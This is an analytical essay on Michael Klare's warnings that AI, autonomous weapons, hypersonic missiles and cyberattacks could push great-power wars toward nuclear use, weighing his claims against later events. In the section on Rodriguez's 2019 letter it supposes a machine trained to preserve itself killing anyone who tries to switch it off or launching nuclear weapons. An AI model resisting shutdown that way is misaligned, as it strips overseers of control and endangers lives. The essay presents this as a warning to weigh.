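# Michael T. Klare's Arms Control Association warnings on AI, autonomy and nuclear escalation

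## Klare's writings and the idea of strategic stability

Michael T. Klare is a scholar of peace and security studies who writes about the danger that new military technologies, especially artificial intelligence, could turn a conventional war between great powers into a nuclear one. Between December 2018 and December 2020 he published six articles on this danger in *Arms Control Today*, a monthly journal. *Assessing the Dangers*, a report published in February 2023, collects revised versions of them. It covers four technologies: autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further human intervention; hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound; cyberweapons; and decision-support systems, software that interprets data for commanders and suggests possible responses. Klare pays particular attention to AI because he sees it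 at work in all four.

### Klare, the association and the report

From 1985 to 2018 Klare was Five College Professor of Peace and World Security Studies, a post shared by Amherst, Hampshire, Mount Holyoke and Smith Colleges and the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. By 2023 he had written 15 books, among them *Resource Wars*, *Blood and Oil* and a study of how the Pentagon thinks about climate change. The first of the six articles appeared in 2018. He is now a senior visiting fellow and board secretary at the Arms Control Association, which publishes the journal. The association's biographical page, *Michael Klare*, lists his field there as emerging technologies and how arms control might limit the harm they do.

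The association is a nonpartisan membership organisation in Washington that promotes public support for arms control. Its chronicle, *50 Years of History and Accomplishments*, traces it to a 1971 project of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It became independent in 1972, and its founders included former officials such as William C. Foster, who had helped negotiate the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Klare writes as an informed advocate, since the association also lobbies, most recently for the extension of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian strategic arsenals.

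There is a funding connection worth knowing about, too. Klare thanks the European Leadership Network for supporting the association's research project on these technologies, and the association notes in its companion report, *Arms Control Tomorrow*, that the German Federal Foreign Office funded the network's wider programme. Klare's last chapter holds up that ministry's conferences as a model. (He had already praised them in December 2020, before the project began, so the money probably doesn't explain the praise.)

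Each article became one chapter:

| Article | Chapter in 2023 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 1. The Challenges of Emerging Technologies | The four technologies and the debate over them |
| March 2019 | 2. Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War | Weapons that choose their own targets |
| June 2019 | 3. An "Arms Race in Speed" | Hypersonic missiles |
| November 2019 | 4. Cyber Battles, Nuclear Outcomes? | Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems |
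| April 2020 | 5. "Skynet" Revisited | Automation of command |
| December 2020 | 6. A Framework Strategy | The combined argument and proposed remedies |

A month after the article on autonomous weapons, the journal printed a letter, *Keep Human Control Over New Weapons* (2019), in which a reader complained that Klare had left out the strategic risks of giving AI a role in command. A year later, Klare devoted an article in the series to those risks.

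The report opens with an exchange from September 2019, when Klare attended a conference at Georgetown University. Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, spoke there for half an hour on the benefits of military AI. Klare asked him whether he had any doubts about using it in nuclear command and control, and Shanahan said this was the one area where he paused. Klare took the answer as typical of officials, whom he found both eager to adopt the technology and deeply anxious about it.

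He also thought that the eagerness got nearly all the space. His example is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the White House. By his count, four of its 756 pages dealt with steps against unintended escalation. Klare says he aims to correct that imbalance by appraising "the likely downsides". He grants that the technologies may bring military benefits but doesn't set out to weigh them, so a reader who wants to know the net effect on the risk of war will need other sources as well. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, asks whether each technology would make a crisis more or less stable, and finds that some could help. Quantum encryption, for example, could make it harder for an enemy to feed false data into a country's warning system.

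### Strategic stability and the firebreak

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons that a state expects to survive an attack so that it can retaliate. These are mainly missile submarines and mobile missiles. If both sides have such forces and trust them, neither gains by striking first, a condition usually called strategic stability. Klare defines it as a condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, even during a crisis. The glossary of his report adds the requirement that neither side has an incentive to build up its nuclear forces.

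Chyba, a Princeton scientist whom Klare cites on the point, says that every definition of strategic stability is contested. He sets two conditions for stability in a crisis. First, leaders must refrain from choosing nuclear war because they expect devastating retaliation. Second, the situation must be robust against mistakes caused by false or misread information or by a breakdown in command, and Klare's warnings are mostly about these mistakes.

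Chyba also shows why it is risky to call a technology destabilising in itself, since the same hardware can affect a crisis quite differently depending on where it is deployed. In the Cold War both superpowers put several warheads on a single missile. Such a missile is a tempting target in a vulnerable silo, because one or two incoming warheads might destroy many. It is not a tempting target on a submarine that nobody can find, though it may still make the other side fear an overwhelming first strike.

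The firebreak is the barrier of weapons, rules and habits that keeps a conventional war from becoming a nuclear one. The United States and the Soviet Union built much of it through agreements, including the hotline of 1963, the first limits on strategic arms in 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Klare argues that the firebreak is shrinking. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019, and he describes all three major powers as developing nuclear warheads for regional or battlefield use.

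Klare worries most about inadvertent escalation, a step towards nuclear use that results from actions not meant to cause it. The weak point is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes the satellites and radars that warn of attack, the links that inform leaders, and the channels that carry launch orders. For cost and convenience, the major powers run parts of NC3 on the same equipment as their conventional forces, which James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls entanglement. The two may share sensors, communications or just a site.

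Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting at sea. One fires conventional missiles at a command centre on the other's coast because officers there are directing attacks on its ships. The attacker has no plan for a nuclear strike, but the same building relays warnings of nuclear attack. The defender's leaders see part of their warning network stop working, with more missiles on the way, and have minutes to decide whether the attacker is disabling the network to prepare for a nuclear strike.

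Klare uses the term "warhead ambiguity" for cases where the defender can't tell whether an incoming missile carries a nuclear warhead. In cases of target ambiguity, the defender may know that the missile is conventional and still conclude that its own nuclear forces are the target. A promise to arm hypersonic missiles only with conventional warheads would reduce warhead ambiguity but not target ambiguity.

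### The general argument

Klare makes his case most concisely in the last of the articles, *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies* (2020). His argument can be set out as the following premises.

1. China, Russia and the United States each think a war among them possible, and each hurries to adopt new technology for fear of falling behind.
2. The new weapons blur the line between conventional and nuclear attack. All three powers have doctrines that favour hitting radars, missile batteries and command centres at the very start of a war, and some of those targets also serve nuclear forces.
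3. Fast missiles and cyberattacks leave leaders less time to find out what is going on.
4. To keep up, armed forces hand more of the interpreting and choosing to machines, which cannot gauge political context and which an enemy can hack or deceive.
5. A government that misreads an attack, or relies on a machine that misreads it, may launch its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them.

The evidence for the first premise is good but limited. Klare cites defence documents in which the United States and China each blame the other for the competition and conclude that they must modernise their own forces. But rivalry isn't the only motive. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War* (March 2019), Klare traces the US Navy's interest in uncrewed ships largely to cost and to the vulnerability of large warships, which would remain concerns even if relations with Beijing improved.

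Klare overstates the third premise. He writes that a defender might have as little as five minutes, the time a hypersonic glide vehicle would need to cover 2,000 miles. That would require a speed of 24,000 miles an hour, more than 30 times the speed of sound. His own tables list Russia's Avangard at Mach 20 or above and China's DF-17 at Mach 5 to 10. At Mach 20 the trip takes eight or nine minutes, and at Mach 10 more than a quarter of an hour. Five minutes is realistic only for a much shorter flight, and ordinary ballistic missiles launched from nearby have long left defenders little time too. Glide vehicles do shorten warning time, because they fly on a low, changeable path that radars pick up late, but by less than Klare's figure suggests.

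The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which is also the one a sceptic should question. A government whose submarines are safe has little reason to launch on an ambiguous signal, because it can absorb the blow, find out what happened and still retaliate. The pressure to launch early comes from doubt about whether the second-strike forces will survive. That doubt is much greater for a country that relies on a modest number of land-based missiles than for one with a large, well-hidden submarine fleet. Klare in effect replies that the new technologies spread the doubt by threatening the forces themselves or the links that command them. The strength of this reply depends on what the weapons can actually find and destroy.

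In Klare's account, nuclear weapons could also be used without anyone making a mistake. The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) among the non-nuclear attacks that US nuclear weapons should deter. Under such a policy, a president could correctly identify a cyberattack on these systems as non-nuclear and still respond with a nuclear weapon. A change of policy might prevent that response, but better information would not.

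### How to judge a warning of this kind

Klare makes different kinds of statement, often within one paragraph, and they need different tests.

Some of Klare's claims are about trends in what armed forces or governments will do. He expects the major powers to field increasingly autonomous weapons, and human oversight to dwindle as they do. Later events can confirm or refute these claims.

Other claims describe a pathway, a chain of events that could lead to nuclear use. They are marked by "could" or "might", as when Klare writes that a state under cyberattack might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. The absence of nuclear war does not refute such a claim, but one can test its links by asking, for example, whether conventional and nuclear forces really share the network in question, or whether leaders would really have no safe option to wait. The false alarms of the Cold War are evidence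 both that warning systems err and that people caught the errors. If one link does not hold, that pathway cannot lead to nuclear use, however alarming the rest of it is. Even if a predicted trend comes true, that does not by itself make any pathway more likely to end in a launch.

Much of the report belongs under neither heading, because Klare is relaying the armed services' plans. In 2019 he reported that naval analysts hoped to buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one destroyer; in the 2023 chapter the figure is dozens. He also reports the Navy's prediction that uncrewed vessels could make up as much as a third of its combat fleet by 2035. If that prediction proves wrong, the error is the Navy's, and it counts against Klare only to the extent that he bases a claim about a trend on it.

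Klare puts no probability on any of the pathways, and the absence of nuclear war in the nearly four years since the report is little help in estimating one. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year. The chance of getting through four years without one is then about 96% (0.99⁴). If the risk is only 0.1% a year, the chance is about 99.6%. Somebody who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would, after four years without nuclear war, favour the lower one by only about 51 to 49. It would take some 250 such years to favour it by ten to one.

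The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but Klare argues that it is rising. If he is right, the past years without nuclear war are even weaker evidence about the years ahead. Yet the difference between the two figures matters, because over a century a yearly risk of 1% gives a 63% chance of nuclear war, while a yearly risk of 0.1% gives a chance of just under 10%.

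## Autonomous weapons as a route to nuclear escalation

In April 2016 the US Navy and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, launched *Sea Hunter*, a 132-foot trimaran with no crew. Its designers wanted it to roam the oceans for months, look for enemy submarines and report them to remote operators. By early 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. Klare opened his March 2019 article with the ship because swarms of its successors might one day attack submarines on their own, including some that carry nuclear missiles.

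### The autonomy race

Klare treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships, can fire by itself at incoming missiles, but it can't go looking for targets, and a sailor can always take over. Israel's Harpy drone is more autonomous. It circles an area for hours, finds enemy radars and destroys them. Armed forces can increase autonomy in small steps. The US Army's 2017 strategy set out a progression from tethered vehicles to remote control and then to fully autonomous systems.

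Klare thinks fear of rivals, as well as cost, pushes armed forces along this scale. In 2018 analysts at the Congressional Research Service thought it "possible if not likely" that enemy systems would leave no time for a human in the loop and so compel the United States to build fully autonomous weapons. Some still argue that the United States may have to build them if its competitors do (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A government could sincerely promise human control and still abandon that control once it seemed to be losing fights. Klare worries that states in such a hurry will field weapons before anyone knows what those weapons can and can't do.

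Klare offers little evidence that any country is behind in this race, as he partly acknowledges. He writes that Pentagon officials hint to Congress that the United States lags behind China and Russia but offer no proof, and that many Chinese drones look like copies of American ones.

Klare's tables are also a poor gauge of the arms race. The 2023 report's list of "Major U.S. Autonomous Weapons Systems" has twelve entries, including the Reaper and the RQ-170, which the same table describes as remotely piloted. People on the ground choose what a Reaper hits. The forecasts for particular programmes are easier to check.

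| What Klare reported in 2023 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed vessels could be up to a third of the Navy's combat fleet by 2035 | In 2023 the Navy set a long-term goal of 381 crewed ships and 134 large uncrewed vessels, which would make 26% |
| The first purpose-built medium surface vessel and Orca drone submarine join the fleet by 2024 | Boeing delivered an Orca test vehicle in December 2023; in 2025 the Navy merged its medium and large surface programmes into one |
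| DARPA is developing a warship with no crew space at all | Its builders finished the ship, *Defiant*, in 2025 |
| The Air Force awards contracts for a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies crewed fighters, from fiscal year 2024 | It chose Anduril and General Atomics in April 2024, and both prototypes flew in 2025 |
| The Army picks a light Robotic Combat Vehicle for prototype development in fiscal year 2026 | The Army moved to cancel the programme in 2025 |

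The aircraft kept roughly to schedule, the ships fell behind and the Army gave up on its vehicle. The services had set these dates themselves, but the delays still matter for Klare's argument because ordinary procurement problems slowed these weapons more than the arms race sped them up.

The American effort has since shifted towards large numbers of cheap drones. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports that the organisers want it to begin operating by October 2027, though Congress must approve a new command of this kind. The memo describes the mission largely in terms of cost, as building affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and making the enemy spend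 more than the United States does. This fits Klare's account of the Navy's motives better than it fits a race in autonomy itself, and many of the drones may well have human pilots.

### What the Pentagon's rules require

In both versions of the chapter, Klare quotes the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), keeps that clause. Neither version of the directive requires a human to approve each attack, and Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

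The directive does require three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Two of them and another senior official must approve it again before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones against sudden attack, if they target equipment rather than people.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a study from a Washington think tank. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to object to the haste. Gallego (2026) feared that the new rules would cut testing or curtail human judgment. He also raised a danger close to one of Klare's, that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded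 weapon into hitting allies or civilians in order to cost the United States its foreign bases. (Klare's illustration of how easily image software goes wrong is an experiment in which it repeatedly took a turtle for a rifle.)

The 90 days ended on 3 September. Nearly three weeks later, *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still described the two-stage senior review as the rule, so American safeguards had not shrunk on paper. It is harder to say how much they restrain anybody because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has put through the review.

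Wood and Hamilton also show why Klare's worry about haste has become more pressing. An army gains by retraining a weapon's software on fresh battlefield data, but even a small change in the data can alter how the software behaves. Testing the new version properly can take longer than the manufacturer needs to produce the next one. Wood and Hamilton want legal and operational advisers inside the firms so that review goes on alongside development, though a government at war might skip the tests.

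### Autonomy in Ukraine

In Ukraine, human control has shrunk mainly because of jamming, which often cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last stretch of a flight. Both sides have therefore fitted drones with software that tracks a target and flies the drone the rest of the way unaided, though the pilot still chooses the target by marking it on a screen.

In 2025, Ukrainian units flew small groups of drones whose software determined when each would strike. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. But most drones in the war that year still had a human pilot.

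This supports Klare's view of where the trend is heading, but not yet his expectation that humans will eventually be "uninvolved entirely". Whether he is right also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means. Under the Pentagon's definition, a drone that completes an attack on a tank its pilot picked out five seconds earlier isn't an autonomous weapon, but it probably is if the pilot picked out only a stretch of road.

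### A drone that loses contact

Much of the March 2019 article is about the laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and to limit harm to civilians. Klare doubts that a machine could do this where fighters mount guns on pickup trucks and hide them under tarpaulins, and he asks whom a court could hold responsible when it failed. These are serious objections to using autonomous weapons in a city, but they matter much less for nuclear escalation, which in Klare's scenarios begins with attacks on command centres, missile launchers and submarines. There may be no civilians near these targets, and a drone could fully obey the laws of war while destroying something essential to the enemy's nuclear forces.

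In 2019 Klare used a drone that fires at its own discretion after losing contact with its controllers only as an example of how people drop out of a decision. By 2023 Klare was describing this scenario as a route to escalation. The Navy and Air Force were testing ships and aircraft that would eventually carry missiles able to reach command centres deep inside enemy territory. If the enemy jammed the link to one of these aircraft, software with permission to carry on alone could determine that the conditions for an attack were met and destroy a command centre that no officer had selected. The enemy could then mistake this for a deliberate strike and hit back hard. The attacker may also not know what its own aircraft has done, and so be unable to explain it in time, a danger Klare doesn't mention.

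Klare warns of "an unintended escalatory spiral" but doesn't say how it would lead to the use of nuclear weapons. For that to happen, the command centre would have to serve nuclear forces as well, or the defender would have to think that its nuclear forces would be attacked next.

The chain starts with a choice, since somebody has to give the software permission to go on and could instead program the aircraft to fly home. The Pentagon has known about the problem since at least 2012, when its directive listed degraded communications among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time. Under the 2023 text, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must break off or get further input from an operator. That rule is sensible, but it will be hard to follow in a war between great powers, because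 jamming would be routine and drones that all turn back when jammed are of little use. Ukraine and Russia have already responded to jamming by giving the software more to do.

Klare's choice of a command centre as the target somewhat hides what autonomy adds. Its location is fixed, so planners can decide long before a war whether to attack it, and an old-fashioned cruise missile could also destroy it. Software has to select targets that move, such as mobile missile launchers, which are an important part of Russia's and China's second-strike forces.

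### A pack of sub-hunters

In his second scenario, Klare asks whether a "wolfpack" of drones closely following a submarine armed with nuclear missiles might provoke its captain to fire. The captain notices that something is following him and can't shake it off. He takes the pursuit for the start of an American first strike and launches his missiles because he expects to lose them within minutes.

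The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that a captain could decide to fire. An American captain can't fire without an order and a code from above, and as far as outsiders know, Moscow keeps similar control. The decision would normally fall to leaders ashore, who would first have to learn that their submarine was in trouble, and submarines avoid transmitting because a signal can give away their position. American attack submarines trailed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, and no captain fired. In 1986 the US Navy said publicly that it would hunt them in a conventional war. But the trailing took place in peacetime, and a government that found a pack behind all its submarines in the middle of a war would have far more reason to panic.

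It is much easier for drones to follow a submarine from port than to find one already at sea. A submarine moving at 5 knots may, a day after its last known position, be anywhere within about 220 km of it, an area of some 155,000 square kilometres, or roughly the size of England and Wales. If each drone could detect a submarine 10 km away (a figure chosen only for illustration), covering that area at once would take about 500 drones, and after two days it would take 2,000. DARPA's first name for *Sea Hunter*, the "Continuous Trail" vehicle, reflects the approach of following a submarine from the start.

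Governments seem to expect that their submarines will stay hidden. The United States is building twelve of the *Columbia* class, which it plans to keep in service into the 2080s, and Britain, France, Russia and China have new missile submarines under construction or in development. These governments know more about detection than outsiders do, so their spending is the best public evidence available, and it counts against any claim that drones will soon make submarines easy to find. It isn't proof, because they have few good alternatives and a rival that had learned to find submarines would keep quiet about it.

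It is more reassuring for some countries than for others. American submarines have two oceans to hide in. China has about six missile submarines in service, which Western analysts consider fairly noisy. To reach the open Pacific, they must pass through straits that the United States and its allies watch. If Klare's scenario happens, it will probably involve a small fleet like China's.

Directive 3000.09 would do little to prevent such escalation because it doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, and an unarmed drone that follows a submarine and reports its position can still frighten the other side.

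### Swarms and nuclear alert

Klare thinks drone swarms could also raise the risk of nuclear war before anyone uses them. If a government believed that an enemy's drones could hunt down its submarines and mobile missiles at once, it would have to take the threat of a disarming first strike seriously. It might then put its nuclear forces on higher alert, which would make a false warning more likely to end in a launch.

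The difficulty of finding submarines only partly answers this concern, because the risk depends on whether leaders believe their submarines are safe. An admiral may be sure that they are and still fail to convince a frightened president.

"Higher alert" can mean different things, though. A government that sends more submarines to sea or moves its mobile launchers out of their garrisons makes them harder to destroy, and so has less reason to fire early, even if the other side finds the activity alarming. Preparing to launch as soon as radars indicate an attack is far more dangerous. A government would be tempted to do that if it no longer believed it could hide its weapons, so this scenario also depends on how well it can hide them, or thinks it can. No nuclear power has publicly raised its alert level because of an enemy's drone swarms.

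### The attack on Russia's bombers

The nearest thing to a test came on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 drones at long-range bombers and other aircraft standing in the open at Russian air bases. The SBU had smuggled the drones into Russia in trucks and parked the trucks near the bases, one of which is in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and roughly half of those were destroyed.

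Operators controlled the drones through Russian mobile-phone networks. The SBU said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to follow a planned route to their targets. If that is right, drones that had lost contact with their pilots have already attacked part of a nuclear arsenal. However, people had chosen the targets beforehand and the drones did nothing Kyiv had not intended, so the attack lacked the most important part of the lost-contact scenario, which is unintended action.

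Russia's published doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks on sites whose loss would disrupt its nuclear forces. President Putin told Trump that he would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia fired about 450 drones and missiles at Ukraine. Russia's defence ministry called the strike a response to Kyiv's "terrorist acts". All of the weapons were conventional, and no government reported a rise in Russia's nuclear alert level.

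Russia lost a noticeable share of its bombers to Ukrainian drones without using nuclear weapons. This is evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces leads quickly to nuclear use. It is weaker evidence against Klare's scenarios, which depend on the fear that a nuclear strike will follow. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and its motive was obvious because the bombers had been firing conventional missiles at its cities. The attack also left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched. Russia would have seen the same attack very differently if the United States had carried it out in the middle of a war.

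### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought in May 2025. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan in retaliation for a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, which it blamed on Pakistan-backed militants. Over the following days both countries sent large numbers of drones across the border, and India said Pakistan had used 300 to 400 in a single night. India used Israeli Harops, a later relative of the Harpy, against Pakistani air defences.

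On 10 May Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base near Rawalpindi, not far from the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. That morning, news outlets reported that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on the use of nuclear weapons. The defence minister denied it. A ceasefire followed within hours.

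Several of the early steps in Klare's argument did occur. One nuclear power attacked another's air defences in the first days of a conflict and then struck close to a nuclear headquarters, where the defender might easily have misread its intentions. The role of autonomy is less clear. A Harop can home in on a radar by itself or let an operator pick the target, and India has not said which mode it used. The most dangerous moment came from missiles that people had aimed. Drones may even have slightly reduced the pressure to escalate, since a government that loses a drone has no dead pilot to avenge, though this could also make it readier to send more. The fighting lasted only four days, so it is weak evidence about what would happen in a war lasting weeks.

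### Rodriguez's letter

In all these scenarios a machine causes or worsens a crisis, and people then decide how to respond. Jonathan Rodriguez, a technology entrepreneur, thought Klare had missed a worse danger. In a letter printed in the Arms Control Association's journal in April 2019, he said he expected AI to soon surpass people at military strategy, as it already had at poker, and governments to be tempted to let it decide when to escalate. Two such systems could then misread each other and escalate almost instantly.

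He added that a machine has nothing to lose. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer's report of an American attack in 1983, was a father of two, whereas a machine might bluff to the point of suicide. A machine trained to preserve itself could be even worse, because it might kill anyone who tried to switch it off, or launch nuclear weapons if it suspected someone was about to.

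The comparison with poker is weaker than it looks, because poker has fixed rules and a known value for every chip, while in a crisis neither government is sure what the other values or even which moves are possible. Rodriguez's ending also requires a government to give a single system control of both the country's nuclear weapons and the system's own off switch. But his main point requires only that commanders believe the other side's machines decide faster than they can.

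## Automated nuclear command and AI decision support

*‘Skynet’ Revisited* (Klare, 2020) examined the computers that would advise a president in a nuclear crisis. The Pentagon was starting to rebuild its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), much of which dated from the Cold War. Klare expected people to keep the final say over a launch, and he did not think the Pentagon was building anything like Skynet, the computer that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*. But he thought machines would do more and more of the work leading up to that decision, judging what an enemy was up to and narrowing down the possible replies.

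The Pentagon had not announced this as a goal. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review asked for better decision-support technology, but the 2020 article notes that it did not list automation itself among its aims. (The 2023 chapter says that it did. The explanation that follows makes sense only with a "not", which somebody probably dropped.)

### Less time and more data

Cold War warning systems gave leaders up to 30 minutes to check an alarm about intercontinental missiles. Klare credits that time with preventing a catastrophe when alarms proved false, and he thinks hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks are taking it away.

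A rocket lifts a hypersonic glide vehicle 40 to 100 miles above the Earth, and the vehicle then coasts along the top of the atmosphere, turning as it goes. A hypersonic cruise missile flies lower and uses an air-breathing engine, which limits its range. The United States wants such weapons mainly to hit radars, missile batteries and command centres with conventional warheads early in a regional war. Russia and China want them for similar uses and also to get nuclear warheads past American missile defences.

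That last motive counts against Klare's argument, because a government that is confident its missiles will get through has less reason to fire them early. The conventional missiles fit his warning much better, especially if their targets include mobile launchers that may carry nuclear weapons.

Russia has fired Kinzhal missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, at Ukraine since 2022. No NATO government is known to have mistaken one for a nuclear attack on itself, but the missiles weren't flying towards NATO countries. Moscow took more care in November 2024, when it notified Washington through a nuclear risk reduction channel shortly before firing the Oreshnik, a new missile with a longer range, at Dnipro.

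Cyberattacks can create urgency without destroying a single missile, because leaders who are losing their communications may fear that they will soon be unable to order a launch at all. Klare describes several ways this could go wrong:

- One side disables the other's military communications at the start of a war, and the victim expects a nuclear strike to follow.
- A government discovers hidden malicious code in its nuclear systems and stops trusting them.
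- Attacks on power grids and banks provoke worse ones in return, until somebody uses missiles.
- A third party fakes a missile launch on a warning system.

Russia did something like the first of these in February 2022, when it attacked the Viasat satellite network, which Ukraine's army used, about an hour before invading. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, so this is evidence only that armed forces will attack communications early. An exchange of attacks on power grids and banks seems the least likely of these routes to nuclear war, since it gives leaders many chances to stop. Hidden code also worries governments because code planted for spying can look much like code planted for sabotage, and a government that finds it in a crisis may not have time to tell which it is.

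Satellites, radars and aircraft send commanders more information than they can read. Supporters of automation think software could sift it, separate false alarms from real ones and list possible responses.

### The link between conventional and nuclear command

The Pentagon's main project of this kind is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a network meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the military services. It began by combining data into summaries, and its planners expect it to recommend weapons as well. In a test in September 2020, software interpreted sensor data, selected a response and directed a howitzer to fire at a mock cruise missile.

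JADC2 is mainly for conventional war, but Gen. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2020 that it and NC3 "are intertwined", though he said parts of NC3 would have to stay separate. In March 2022 Adm. Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told senators that the systems had to overlap "to a great extent".

Klare infers that the conventional system will serve as a model for the nuclear one or become part of it. He fears that data from a conventional battle will flow automatically into nuclear threat assessments and raise the alert level. Neither officer said that software would set alert levels, and a shared network could also carry the evidence that exposes a false alarm. But a shared network could be dangerous even without automated launch. If software in the conventional network wrongly labels a convoy as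 nuclear missile launchers, officers in the nuclear system may see the label without knowing how doubtful it was.

### The argument for a dead hand

In a 2019 commentary for the website War on the Rocks, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that an attack might soon leave American leaders too little time to respond. They suggested an AI system with "predetermined response decisions" that could detect an attack, decide how to respond, and direct the nuclear forces itself. Shanahan, the general whom Klare questioned at Georgetown that September, had read the article. On whether the country needed such a system, he said, "No. We do not."

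The idea has a Soviet precedent. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them, so they built Perimeter, a system that would monitor Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion and check whether communications with Moscow had been lost. If both had happened, it would alert launch officers, who had authority to fire without further orders. Russian media say that Perimeter still exists and uses some form of AI.

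A system like this could let leaders wait out a doubtful alarm, since they would know that retaliation will follow even if they die, but only if the system itself waits for explosions. Lowther and McGiffin were worried about warning time, which suggests a system that would act before any missile had landed, when the alarm could still be false. The United States also has submarines at sea that could retaliate days later. For that, somebody with authority has to survive to give the order, which faster software doesn't ensure.

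### How the software could fail

Klare's first objection to decision-support software is that it has almost no data to learn from. Apart from the two bombs dropped on Japan, nobody has used nuclear weapons in war, and simulations can't reliably predict how leaders would behave. The problem is worse for predicting an attack than for detecting a launch. Because countries test missiles all the time, engineers have decades of data on what a rocket launch looks like from space, but they have none on how a government behaves in the days before a surprise nuclear attack.

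Software also has trouble inferring an enemy's intent. Klare gives the example of a sudden movement of enemy troops, which might mean an attack or a routine rotation. An analyst can use their sense of the current political situation to judge which is more likely, whereas a machine may default to the worst-case interpretation.

His example of human judgment is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer in Rodriguez's letter. On the night of 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, knew the system was new, and had no confirmation of the launches from ground radars. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

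Klare overstates the case when he writes that machines "are not capable of such doubts or hesitations". A programmer could easily write a rule that treats a five-missile attack as suspicious, or one that waits for radar to confirm what satellites report. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and the next false alarm may look nothing like the one Petrov faced. Petrov's case also doesn't show that people are reliable. He later said that he had put the odds of a real attack at about even, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

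An enemy could also hack the software or feed it false data, which Klare calls spoofing. A nuclear power gains nothing by convincing its rival that missiles are on the way, but a terrorist group might want to do so. A government planning a first strike would instead try to hide its missiles, and a rival that knew this was possible would be less reassured by a screen that showed no attack.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice over one's own judgment, especially under stress. Klare imagines a president who accepts a computer's advice to retaliate instead of looking for alternatives. Soldiers have made this kind of mistake with simpler machines. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew, with about a minute to decide, fired and killed both men aboard.

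Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that lists of options generated by software may leave out creative solutions. This may limit even a president who distrusts the computer. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, so his warning is close to its current position.

Klare's last danger, a "flash war", comes from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. It might go like this:

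1. During a crisis, one country sends its mobile missiles out of their garrisons as a precaution.
2. Its rival's software takes this for preparation for an attack and orders its own forces to get ready.
3. The first country's software treats that response as confirmation and orders further preparations.
4. The cycle repeats before officers on either side have worked out what started it.
5. Each government now sees an enemy that really is ready to fire, and one of them launches.

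The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other helped drive American share prices down by about 9% in minutes. Prices recovered most of the loss by the end of the day. A war would be harder to stop, since no one can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everybody. But it would also unfold more slowly, because a truck-mounted missile launcher takes far longer to leave its garage than the milliseconds needed to trade a share. The scenario also requires governments to let software order preparations without human approval. If an officer has to approve each step, the same spiral can still happen, but people have more chances to interrupt it.

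### Shanahan's second warning

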